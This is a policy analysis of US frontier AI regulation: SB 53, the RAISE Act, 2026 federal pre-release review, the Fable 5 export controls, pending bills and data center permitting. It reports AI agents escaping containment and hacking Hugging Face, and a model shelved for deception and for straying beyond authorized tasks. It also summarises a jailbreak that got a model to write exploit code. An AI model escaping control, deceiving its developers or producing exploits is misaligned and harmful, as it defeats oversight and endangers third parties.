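An analyst writing for Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, objected that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm" and lacked clear standards. The law does fine companies over documents, statements and failures to follow their own plans, whether or not anyone gets hurt. But a law that applied only after tangible harm would be a liability law, and much of the industry had fought one a year earlier. The complaint about standards is stronger, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to write one that promises little.

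Other critics thought that legislators had weakened the law too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) reported that they did so after lobbying by the tech industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025), said that late amendments had narrowed the protections for employees who report dangers. The main protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would have protected all of a developer's employees, and many of its contractors and advisers.

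Public trust was part of the argument for SB 53, too. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) said that the law would help build trust while continuing to spur innovation, and the statute says that trust would benefit from more information. There is reason to doubt that the law will have this effect, since researchers found no rise in trust after the GDPR took effect and few customers will read a frontier AI framework.

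### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, only after legislators agreed to change it. She said the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She objected that an unclear law creates legal uncertainty, and sought to resolve this by making New York's law more like California's.

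The rewritten version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It borrows most of SB 53's language, including its computing power and revenue thresholds. The original bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The rewrite also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains, so a developer now risks at most $1 million for its first violation and $3 million for each later one.

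Some differences remain. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main ones:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred.
- Large developers must file a statement that names their owners and renew it every two years.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write further rules, including new reporting duties.

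Only public officials can enforce New York's law, whereas California also lets employees sue over retaliation.

States have so far mostly copied one another's frontier AI laws, though companies often warn that every state will write its own rules. Illinois has also passed a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A company that reports an incident to New York within three days will also meet California's 15-day limit, so a second law mainly adds a second set of filings. The laws could still diverge, because New York's office can add duties without new legislation. This power makes the law easier to update but its future cost harder to predict.

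### Do the thresholds spare small firms?

A startup that builds a product on another company's model has almost no obligations under SB 53. On the most natural reading, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model using little computing power is not a frontier developer. SB 1047 would have covered companies that fine-tuned another developer's model, but only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning.

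A small company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report, tell the state about critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53's fines apply only to large developers, though, so the state has little means of enforcing these duties on small ones.

Dropping the $100 million condition will matter more as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $50 million. SB 1047 would no longer have covered that run, but SB 53 still will, and it will gradually reach smaller companies. The revenue test exempts those companies from the expensive duties, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

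California's revenue test protects small firms, but it can also exempt a well-funded newcomer, because revenue doesn't measure danger. A startup that raised $5 billion from investors, spent most of it on one enormous model and had sales of $50 million would owe the state no safety framework, although its model might be as capable as any.

The thresholds therefore address most of Frazier's concern about fixed costs, at least on paper. Market data will probably never show whether that holds in practice for these laws, because too few companies train models at this scale for economists to compare many firms just above the revenue threshold with many just below it, as they could with the thousands of businesses under the GDPR.

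### OpenAI backs a California bill

A year after its CEQA letter, OpenAI urged Newsom to sign a different AI safety bill. Its August 28 letter, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), strongly supports the bill, which is meant to protect children who use chatbots. Among other things, the bill would require companies to determine users' ages, address safety risks before offering a product to young people, submit to independent audits and give parents controls.

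These duties are in some ways heavier than those in SB 53, which doesn't require audits. In its letter, OpenAI says it accepts them mainly because the bill would keep AI available to teenagers and would treat chatbots differently from addictive social media feeds. According to the letter, nearly nine in ten of the teenagers who use ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. The company also says it already provides much of what the bill requires, through a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger default protections.

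OpenAI's two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. In 2025 it argued that states lack the expertise to test models for national security risks, but regulating child safety does not require secret information. The child safety rules would also serve OpenAI's interests, since they would cost it less than they would cost a competitor that has not built a version for teenagers, and they might head off a ban on chatbots for minors. A company's support for one safety bill is therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to the next. Its response depends on whether it already complies and whether it can keep selling the product.

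### The first year of SB 53

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services has until January 1, 2027 to begin publishing yearly summaries of the critical incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general has the same deadline for summaries of whistleblower reports. Until those summaries appear, outsiders can't easily count incident or whistleblower reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

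Evidence on how much SB 53 burdens developers is indirect. The statute notes that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so their added expense is probably small compared with the cost of training a model. The law also does not require a delay, since a company may publish its report on the day it releases the model. *Trust but Verify* describes striking advances in mathematics and coding during the year after the law passed. Those advances might have come faster without SB 53, but its requirements give no reason to expect a large effect.

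Disclosure is harder to judge, because companies write the documents themselves and can remove trade secrets and security details. They must explain each removal and keep the full version for five years. Moses (2026), an advocate of stricter rules, argues in the post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that companies' risk reports consistently understate threats and leave out important information. SB 53 gives the state no auditors to test that claim.

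The clearest example of how California applies SB 53 is its response to a hack by OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the statute, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other kinds of critical incident are stolen model weights that lead to injury, harm on a catastrophic scale, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

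SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly, to include a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face hack might well have qualified, and OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to report it. The company could still have argued that one hack did not make mass casualties or a $500 million loss more likely. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that Newsom should have chosen the original bill. New York's law defines incidents much as California's does, so its shorter deadline would probably not have helped.

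On September 18, 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Newsom issued an order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Moses writes that the order gave agencies until November 16 to recommend policies on mandatory independent checks, auditors stationed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. It also told them to speed up work on two new auditing laws, neither of which requires developers to undergo an audit. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, whose findings a court may consider if someone later sues the developer. The other requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence from 2029.

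Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator have since gone further by introducing a bill to slow AI development. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* describes the bill as setting "speed limits".

These events support part of the backlash argument. An incident too minor for the state's reporting rules revived ideas that the governor had rejected two years before, and SB 53 did not prevent that. SB 1047 would have done better only if its tests, shutdown plans and audits had stopped the agents from escaping. They might have, but companies can test a model carefully and still miss the way it fails.

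The same events partly support the companies' fear that SB 53 was a first step toward stricter rules, though a hack seems to have pushed California in that direction more than anything in the law did.

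## United States federal review of AI models before release

Congress has passed no frontier AI law like California's, so developers have even fewer formal obligations to the federal government than to the state. Yet in June and July 2026, shortly after President Trump signed an order ruling out any approval requirement, his administration kept two companies' newest models from the public for weeks.

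### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

At a hearing in May 2023, senators suggested licensing powerful AI systems, and the witnesses, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, supported at least part of the idea. OpenAI openly favored licensing at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Soon after the hearing, R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* raised most of the objections that critics repeated in 2026. It argued that an agency responsible for every use of AI would have to understand policing, transportation and music, and so would end up regulating the whole economy. It also argued that companies that helped write the first rules could use them to raise their rivals' costs, and that many audits would be out of date before they were finished because developers update their systems weekly or even daily. The first objection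 is much weaker against a regulator that looks for a few severe dangers in a few models, which is the kind of review the government set up in 2026.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. That spring Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering requiring advanced models to be "proven safe" before release, "just like an FDA drug". The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon backed away from the remark and promised to empower innovators, "not bureaucracy".

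Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, answered Hassett in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, published in Out of Control. He cited the FDA's slow approval of blood pressure drugs. A typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, he wrote, while AI models often last only 10 to 15 months. Like Frazier, he expected the rules to favor large companies over startups. He also argued that a veto over software that produces speech looks like unconstitutional censorship in advance.

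Comparing years with months exaggerates the likely delay, because nobody has proposed a review of AI models as slow as drug trials. Chilson also accepts voluntary testing and early access for cybersecurity defenders, which is close to what the president ordered a few weeks later. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, worried more about White House power. If the White House alone can keep a company from earning revenue, it can demand concessions, and it might later make demands about what the model may say.

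### The June executive order

According to *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, an order the White House had ready in May would reportedly have asked developers to share their most capable models with the government for up to 90 days before release. Trump pulled it on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. The White House called off the signing ceremony hours beforehand, after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other tech leaders reportedly objected by phone. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, found another objection more revealing, which was that a voluntary review could turn into licensing.

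Twelve days later Trump signed a shorter version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of the government's electronic spying and cyber defense, tests models against a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and its director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days, and the developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model before everyone else.

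The order counts its review period of up to 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait more than a month. News reports, such as PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), described the process as a review of up to a month before public release. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

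The order says that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. A writer for Just Security pointed out that the president could not have created one anyway without a new statute or a power Congress had already granted. Ten days after the signing, the administration used a power Congress had already granted.

### How Fable 5 disappeared and came back

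Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

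The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

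If that account is right, the controls removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that result, but the government has published no evidence against it. The Cato Institute writes that officials justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report from an expert evaluation.

On June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older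 model.

Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much effort an attack still needs and how easily others could find the method. Amazon's method would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were accurate. Such a scale could eventually give a regulator something like the NRC's dose limits, although so far the companies are writing it themselves.

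### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

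The Center for American Progress, a center-left think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, because the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who sees it first and when the public gets it. The Center interprets the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which would explain why OpenAI agreed to a request that had no legal force.

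In early August, officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but they did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare that October, the Center's Adam Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported that by early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

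### How many weeks it cost

The delays were short. The table compares them with the windows in the two versions of the order and with delays companies chose themselves.

| Case | Who caused the wait | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 offline, June 12 to July 1 | Government | 2.7 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 limited to partners, June 26 to at least July 8 | Government request | At least 1.7 weeks |
| Early access under the signed order | Developer's agreement with government | Up to 4.3 weeks |
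| Early access under the May draft | Developer's agreement with government | Up to 12.9 weeks |
| From Mythos announcement in April to Fable 5 on June 9 | Anthropic | About 6 to 10 weeks |
| From planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November | OpenAI | About 2 to 6 weeks |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Reuters cited The Wall Street Journal, which had described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. A different model came out in November, so the figure in the table measures how long customers waited for a replacement.

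The companies' own caution delayed models for at least as long as the government did. The two kinds of delay may be partly connected, because a developer that saw Fable 5 disappear in June had more reason to hold back a doubtful model in September. Government testing can also overlap with the developer's own tests, and a 30-day window then adds much less than 30 days.

Under the break-even formula for delay and backlash, a 19-day wait saves time on average if it cuts the chance of a five-year stoppage by just over 1 percentage point. Four consecutive 30-day waits would have to cut it by about 6.6 points. These thresholds are low, but by Anthropic's account the June controls may not have cut the risk at all.

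Delays this short also have little effect on the value of faster permits. Amazon took about 16 months to go from clearing land in Indiana to running its first seven buildings there. While officials test the latest model, the chips in a data center can run older models or train the next one. Only a much slower review, or one that reduced demand for AI, would leave new buildings idle.

The sudden loss of Fable 5 probably did more damage than the weeks without it. Customers had already started using the model, and nobody could tell them when it would return. Lawyers at the firm Fenwick now advise businesses that depend on frontier models to treat federal review as a risk to their plans (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). This supports the claim that unclear rules slow adoption, although nobody has measured how much business was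 lost to the uncertainty.

### The case against this review, and the case for a better one

Critics on the left and right agree most strongly that the review lacks a standard for release. In June, a writer for the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to President Biden, called the review an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so never hired the experts they now needed.

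Cato opposes FDA-style approval for AI but considers the current arrangement worse in some ways. The FDA must tie its decisions to specific risks, give reasons and answer to Congress and the courts, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. The secrecy also removes the main commercial benefit of approval, since a verdict helps buyers only if they know what the regulator tested. The public learned from Anthropic's own announcement that government researchers thought highly of Fable 5's safeguards.

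Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would help developers prepare for it and might teach attackers something. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers at least know whether the government will review their models. The screen would be hard to design well. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen notes that a model may look unremarkable in isolated testing and still become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software.

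A second worry is favoritism. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the controls were really part of the administration's feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The restrictions on OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, weaken this suspicion, but OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order. Politico reported that Anthropic had first resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, so the different treatment could reflect either that resistance or the older feud. Outsiders could tell which if the government published its reasons and a court could review them.

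There is less evidence for Chilson's prediction that the review would help large firms. The two companies it held back were among the largest in the industry. RANE's analysts think the benefit went to Chinese developers, who can sell competing models without US government review. A small American developer would still face a problem if its model crossed the NSA's threshold, because it could not look up the threshold beforehand and might have no older model to sell while it waited.

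Most critics still want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress says Congress may need to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic asks for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the June order built most of what a workable system needs and failed mainly by leaving participation voluntary.

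The best argument for reviewing hacking ability in particular is that defenders can use the same ability. A bank or hospital that gets a model a month before the public can find and fix the holes in its own software, and those fixes last after the model comes out. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate this work. Delaying release therefore provides some lasting safety even if the government never blocks a model, as long as the trusted partners use the time to fix their software.

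Any such system depends on staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian office that had tested frontier models for the government. In comments on a blueprint for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that a requirement to test before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep pace. It adds that, with roughly five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The FDA's experience with user fees suggests that funding reviewers can shorten reviews without lowering standards.

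The administration has also relied on promises. Companies joined the White House in a voluntary accord on September 29, 2026. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that, so the companies must choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

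### One federal rule or fifty state rules

Developers want the federal government to settle how it reviews models and to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Supporters tried again that fall through the annual defense bill and failed.

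In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress to do so. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

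In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers in exchange for overriding state laws. The override would have lasted three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and could have applied to all three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

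Brad Carson, who leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected in a statement published by ArcaMax that the draft would turn a floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling". The head of another safety group praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its override of state laws.

Whether a federal law that overrides state AI rules serves both growth and safety depends on what replaces those rules. The 2025 moratorium offered no replacement. A federal law that combined California's duties with audits would extend protection to every state and spare developers duplicate filings. The savings would be modest, however, because California and New York already require nearly the same documents.

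Companies would probably save more by escaping laws like Colorado's, which cover many ordinary uses of AI. But a federal law about catastrophes would not protect people whom a hiring program unfairly rejects, so using it to override Colorado's law would remove a protection without replacing it. Limiting the override to subjects the federal law regulates would avoid this, but it would leave in place much of the patchwork of state laws that companies complain about.

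As with Liscow's bargain over environmental review, one side of the trade would be more durable than the other, because the federal duties would depend on an agency that a later president or Congress could deprive of resources. The three-year limit in the June draft partly addressed this problem, since states could have resumed regulating afterward if federal enforcement proved weak. But it would have given companies only three years of certainty.

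### The bills pending in December 2026

Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The first version would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, with duties that varied with the developer's size, Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

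Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stricter proposals appeared in the week before December 4. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table adds a confidential Anthropic bill that Politico published in October, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

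| Proposal | Power over release | Small firms | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | Government can block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding safety standards | July version scaled duties to the developer's size | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Advanced models need approval before release | Need approval only if they build an advanced model | Stronger ones survive |
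| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government can block models and limit how fast capabilities grow; its evaluators work inside companies | Liable, like large firms, if their models harm third parties by unintended actions | Stronger ones survive |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Outside evaluators need no license, which may make audits cheaper | Some overridden; Anthropic promised to rewrite this part |

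Only the MONITOR Act is full approval regulation. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If a regulator only has the power to block models, they are released unless it acts, so a short-staffed agency will let most of them through. The same agency would hold everything up if each model needed its approval. One middle course, based on the 1938 drug law, would let a company go ahead unless the regulator objects by a deadline.

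Anthropic's draft would make it much harder for the government to block a model. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under the draft's test, the government would probably have struggled to justify the June controls, at least if Amazon's method gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The test might also keep officials from blocking a truly dangerous model, because they would need proof of imminent catastrophe before much of the evidence existed.

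None of the four should burden a startup that only builds on another company's model, as long as the final texts stay limited to developers of advanced AI. Among covered companies, an approval requirement is hardest on a newcomer whose only product is awaiting approval, while liability may be too weak a constraint on a company with few assets. The size tiers in the July version of the FRONTIER Act come closest to addressing the problem of fixed costs, though a small company can build a dangerous model.

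None of the three bills in Congress still preempts state law, and the original trade has largely disappeared as a result. Developers would have federal duties on top of their state ones instead of a single clear standard, so they have less reason to support a bill. Safety advocates no longer have to give up state laws to get a federal regulator. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

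## Building permits tied to AI policy conditions

Lawmakers have mostly stopped trying to trade preemption of state AI laws for federal safety duties. The government can also offer developers faster data center approvals if they accept duties on AI. President Biden ordered such a bargain in his last week in office. President Trump continued the search for federal data center sites but dropped the AI conditions.

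### Biden's offer and its terms

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025. It told the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three sites, if possible, for data centers able to train the most capable models. Companies would compete to lease the sites and would own what they built.

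Agencies would give these projects priority, assign staff to their environmental reviews, and study the effects common to data centers once instead of repeating the work for each project. They aimed to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025. The winners would pay fair market value for the land, plus the cost of the reviews, new transmission and eventual removal of the facilities, so the government was offering land and faster permitting without a subsidy.

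The table lists the main conditions.

| Subject | What the company had to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights | Lease term |
| Investors | Report who finances the site and the AI work there, and limit the role of anyone the government objects to on national security grounds | Lease term |
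| Model evaluation | Sign an agreement with the federal AI Safety Institute for joint research and evaluations of models developed, run or stored at the site | Lease term |
| National security use | Join recurring assessments of models developed there, and offer them to the government at market rates or better | Lease term |
| Clean power | Buy enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour | Lease term |
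| American chips | Use a share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify them for use | Lease term |
| Small firms | Plan to offer spare computing power to startups on equal terms | Lease term |
| Labor | Plan for high standards, such as prevailing wages, registered apprentices and a union agreement signed before hiring | One of 16 criteria for choosing winners |

The departments had to include the lease terms only as far as their legal authority and the national interest allowed. "Clean power" included gas plants that captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide emissions.

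The evaluation term was modest, since a company had to cooperate with the institute, but its models did not have to pass a test and the institute could not block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to voluntary testing in 2024, so the term would mainly have brought in other developers. The security term was stricter, since Biden also told the Defense Department to write rules within a year to protect computing hardware on its sites, with penalties for violations.

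### What Trump kept

On July 23, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) said Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The revocation also removed the security and evaluation terms, which had little to do with diversity or climate. The Energy Department had not yet asked for bids on its sites, so Biden's terms did not bind anyone there.

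Trump's order offered developers more benefits with fewer conditions. A data center project can qualify by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or committing $500 million. Qualifying projects may receive loans, grants or tax incentives, and agencies must look for ways to exempt them from long environmental reviews. If federal aid covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies presume that the aid alone does not trigger a NEPA review. The order contains no terms on model evaluation, clean power or labor. It mentions security only in general terms, for example by allowing leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations".

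The Energy Department listed 16 possible federal sites in April 2025 and chose four of them the day after Trump signed his order (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, 2025). In March 2026 it added a project at Portsmouth, Ohio, with SB Energy, owned by the Japanese group SoftBank. The table shows the sites' status as of August 2026, except for Idaho, where the latest information is from October 2025.

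| Site | Status | Planned size of data center |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Department leasing land to an SB Energy affiliate; OpenAI agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Department chose the investment firm Brookfield as developer | 1.8 gigawatts |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Department chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease | 1 gigawatt |
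| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Department turned down all proposals for now | None |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Department had asked for proposals | Not announced |

The government still attaches conditions, but the ones it has announced concern electricity and pollution. At Portsmouth, a former uranium plant, SB Energy promised to pay for $4.2 billion of transmission lines and for a faster cleanup, according to a Department of Energy fact sheet. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) says the Paducah project will have more generating and storage capacity than the campus needs, in line with a White House pledge to protect electricity customers. Neither announcement mentions testing AI models or protecting their weights, though the leases might.

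Dropping Biden's conditions has not produced data centers by his deadlines. He wanted construction to start by January 2026 and the sites to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) reports that the first 800 megawatts in Ohio should be ready in 2028 and that building will continue until 2032. Paducah's developers expect to finish in 2031. Biden's dates were only targets, and his conditions might have caused more delay, but the slow progress since they were dropped must have other causes.

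Nobody has replaced the security terms with a general rule. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* reported that no federal agency was responsible for studying new risks to data centers and coordinating the industry's response.

### Special compute zones

In *Special Compute Zones*, IFP, the think tank that wants to limit NEPA lawsuits, proposed regions where the government would help companies build AI data centers of at least 5 gigawatts in exchange for stronger security. The government would speed up permits, lend money for new kinds of power plants and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president prioritize national security orders, to get data centers scarce equipment such as gas turbines sooner. Companies would have to protect their models against the most capable foreign hackers, and the government would help them design and test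 the defenses and vet their staff.

IFP defends the condition by arguing that developers are competing with one another. A company that spends enough on security to stop state-backed hackers may fall behind one that does not, even though a stolen model could harm the whole country. If faster access to energy is worth more to the company than the security it must pay for, it can protect its models without falling behind.

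This works only if all the main competitors want the reward. If three developers enter the zones and a fourth builds on private land in Texas, the fourth avoids the security costs, and the others may lose part of their advantage, depending on how much time the zones save them. A legal duty on every developer would avoid this problem, but Congress would have to pass it. The zones also mainly address theft. A well-guarded model can still behave dangerously or help a paying customer do harm, so the proposal covers only part of what AI safety laws are meant to prevent.

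IFP thought Biden had required too little security and done too little about permits. It also criticized his reliance on clean power, because it expected gas to supply much of the electricity in the near term. IFP (2025) submitted the idea of the zones in March 2025, when the Trump administration was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan. Trump's July order offered federal land, financial support and lighter environmental review, much as IFP had asked, but left out the security requirements.

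Special compute zones have therefore been proposed but not created. CFG's *Special Compute Zones submission* proposes a European version, in which the EU would require member states to create zones with special rules for data centers, energy and security.

IFP's methods could also increase opposition. IFP favors federal land partly because local governments have less control there. It suggests that agencies could keep parts of an environmental review secret when a project involves classified information, which would make lawsuits harder. That might save time, but people may distrust a project more if they cannot see why officials approved it, and some of that distrust could spread to AI in general.

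### Rewards for states with light AI rules

The Abundance Institute gave the administration nearly opposite advice in the same consultation. In *Comment on Request for Information*, Chilson and Smith (2025) wanted agencies to prioritize federal permitting for projects in states with "AI-friendly regulatory environments, as determined by the Administration". They also wanted agencies to specify when a state's AI laws would cost it federal money, including semiconductor subsidies and funding from the $42.5 billion broadband program. They counted more than 700 AI bills in state legislatures and saw the growing patchwork of laws as a threat to American leadership.

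Trump took a similar approach to funding in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, telling the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband funds, as far as federal law allowed. He did not tie permits to those laws, so that half of the proposal remains untried.

IFP would ask the company that gets the permit to accept the condition. Under the Abundance Institute's plan, a state legislature's decisions would speed up or delay a developer's project. The legislature might respond if it wanted the jobs and tax revenue, but a California solar farm could also lose its place in the queue because of a state chatbot law. Moving a project out of California would not exempt an AI developer from the state's SB 53, which applies regardless of where the chips are.

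The threat would also be weak in the many places where data centers need few federal approvals, as the Indiana one did. It would matter more in western states with much federal land. An agency could perhaps change the order in which it handles applications, but the Clean Water Act gives the Army Corps no obvious basis for refusing a wetland permit over a state's AI law.

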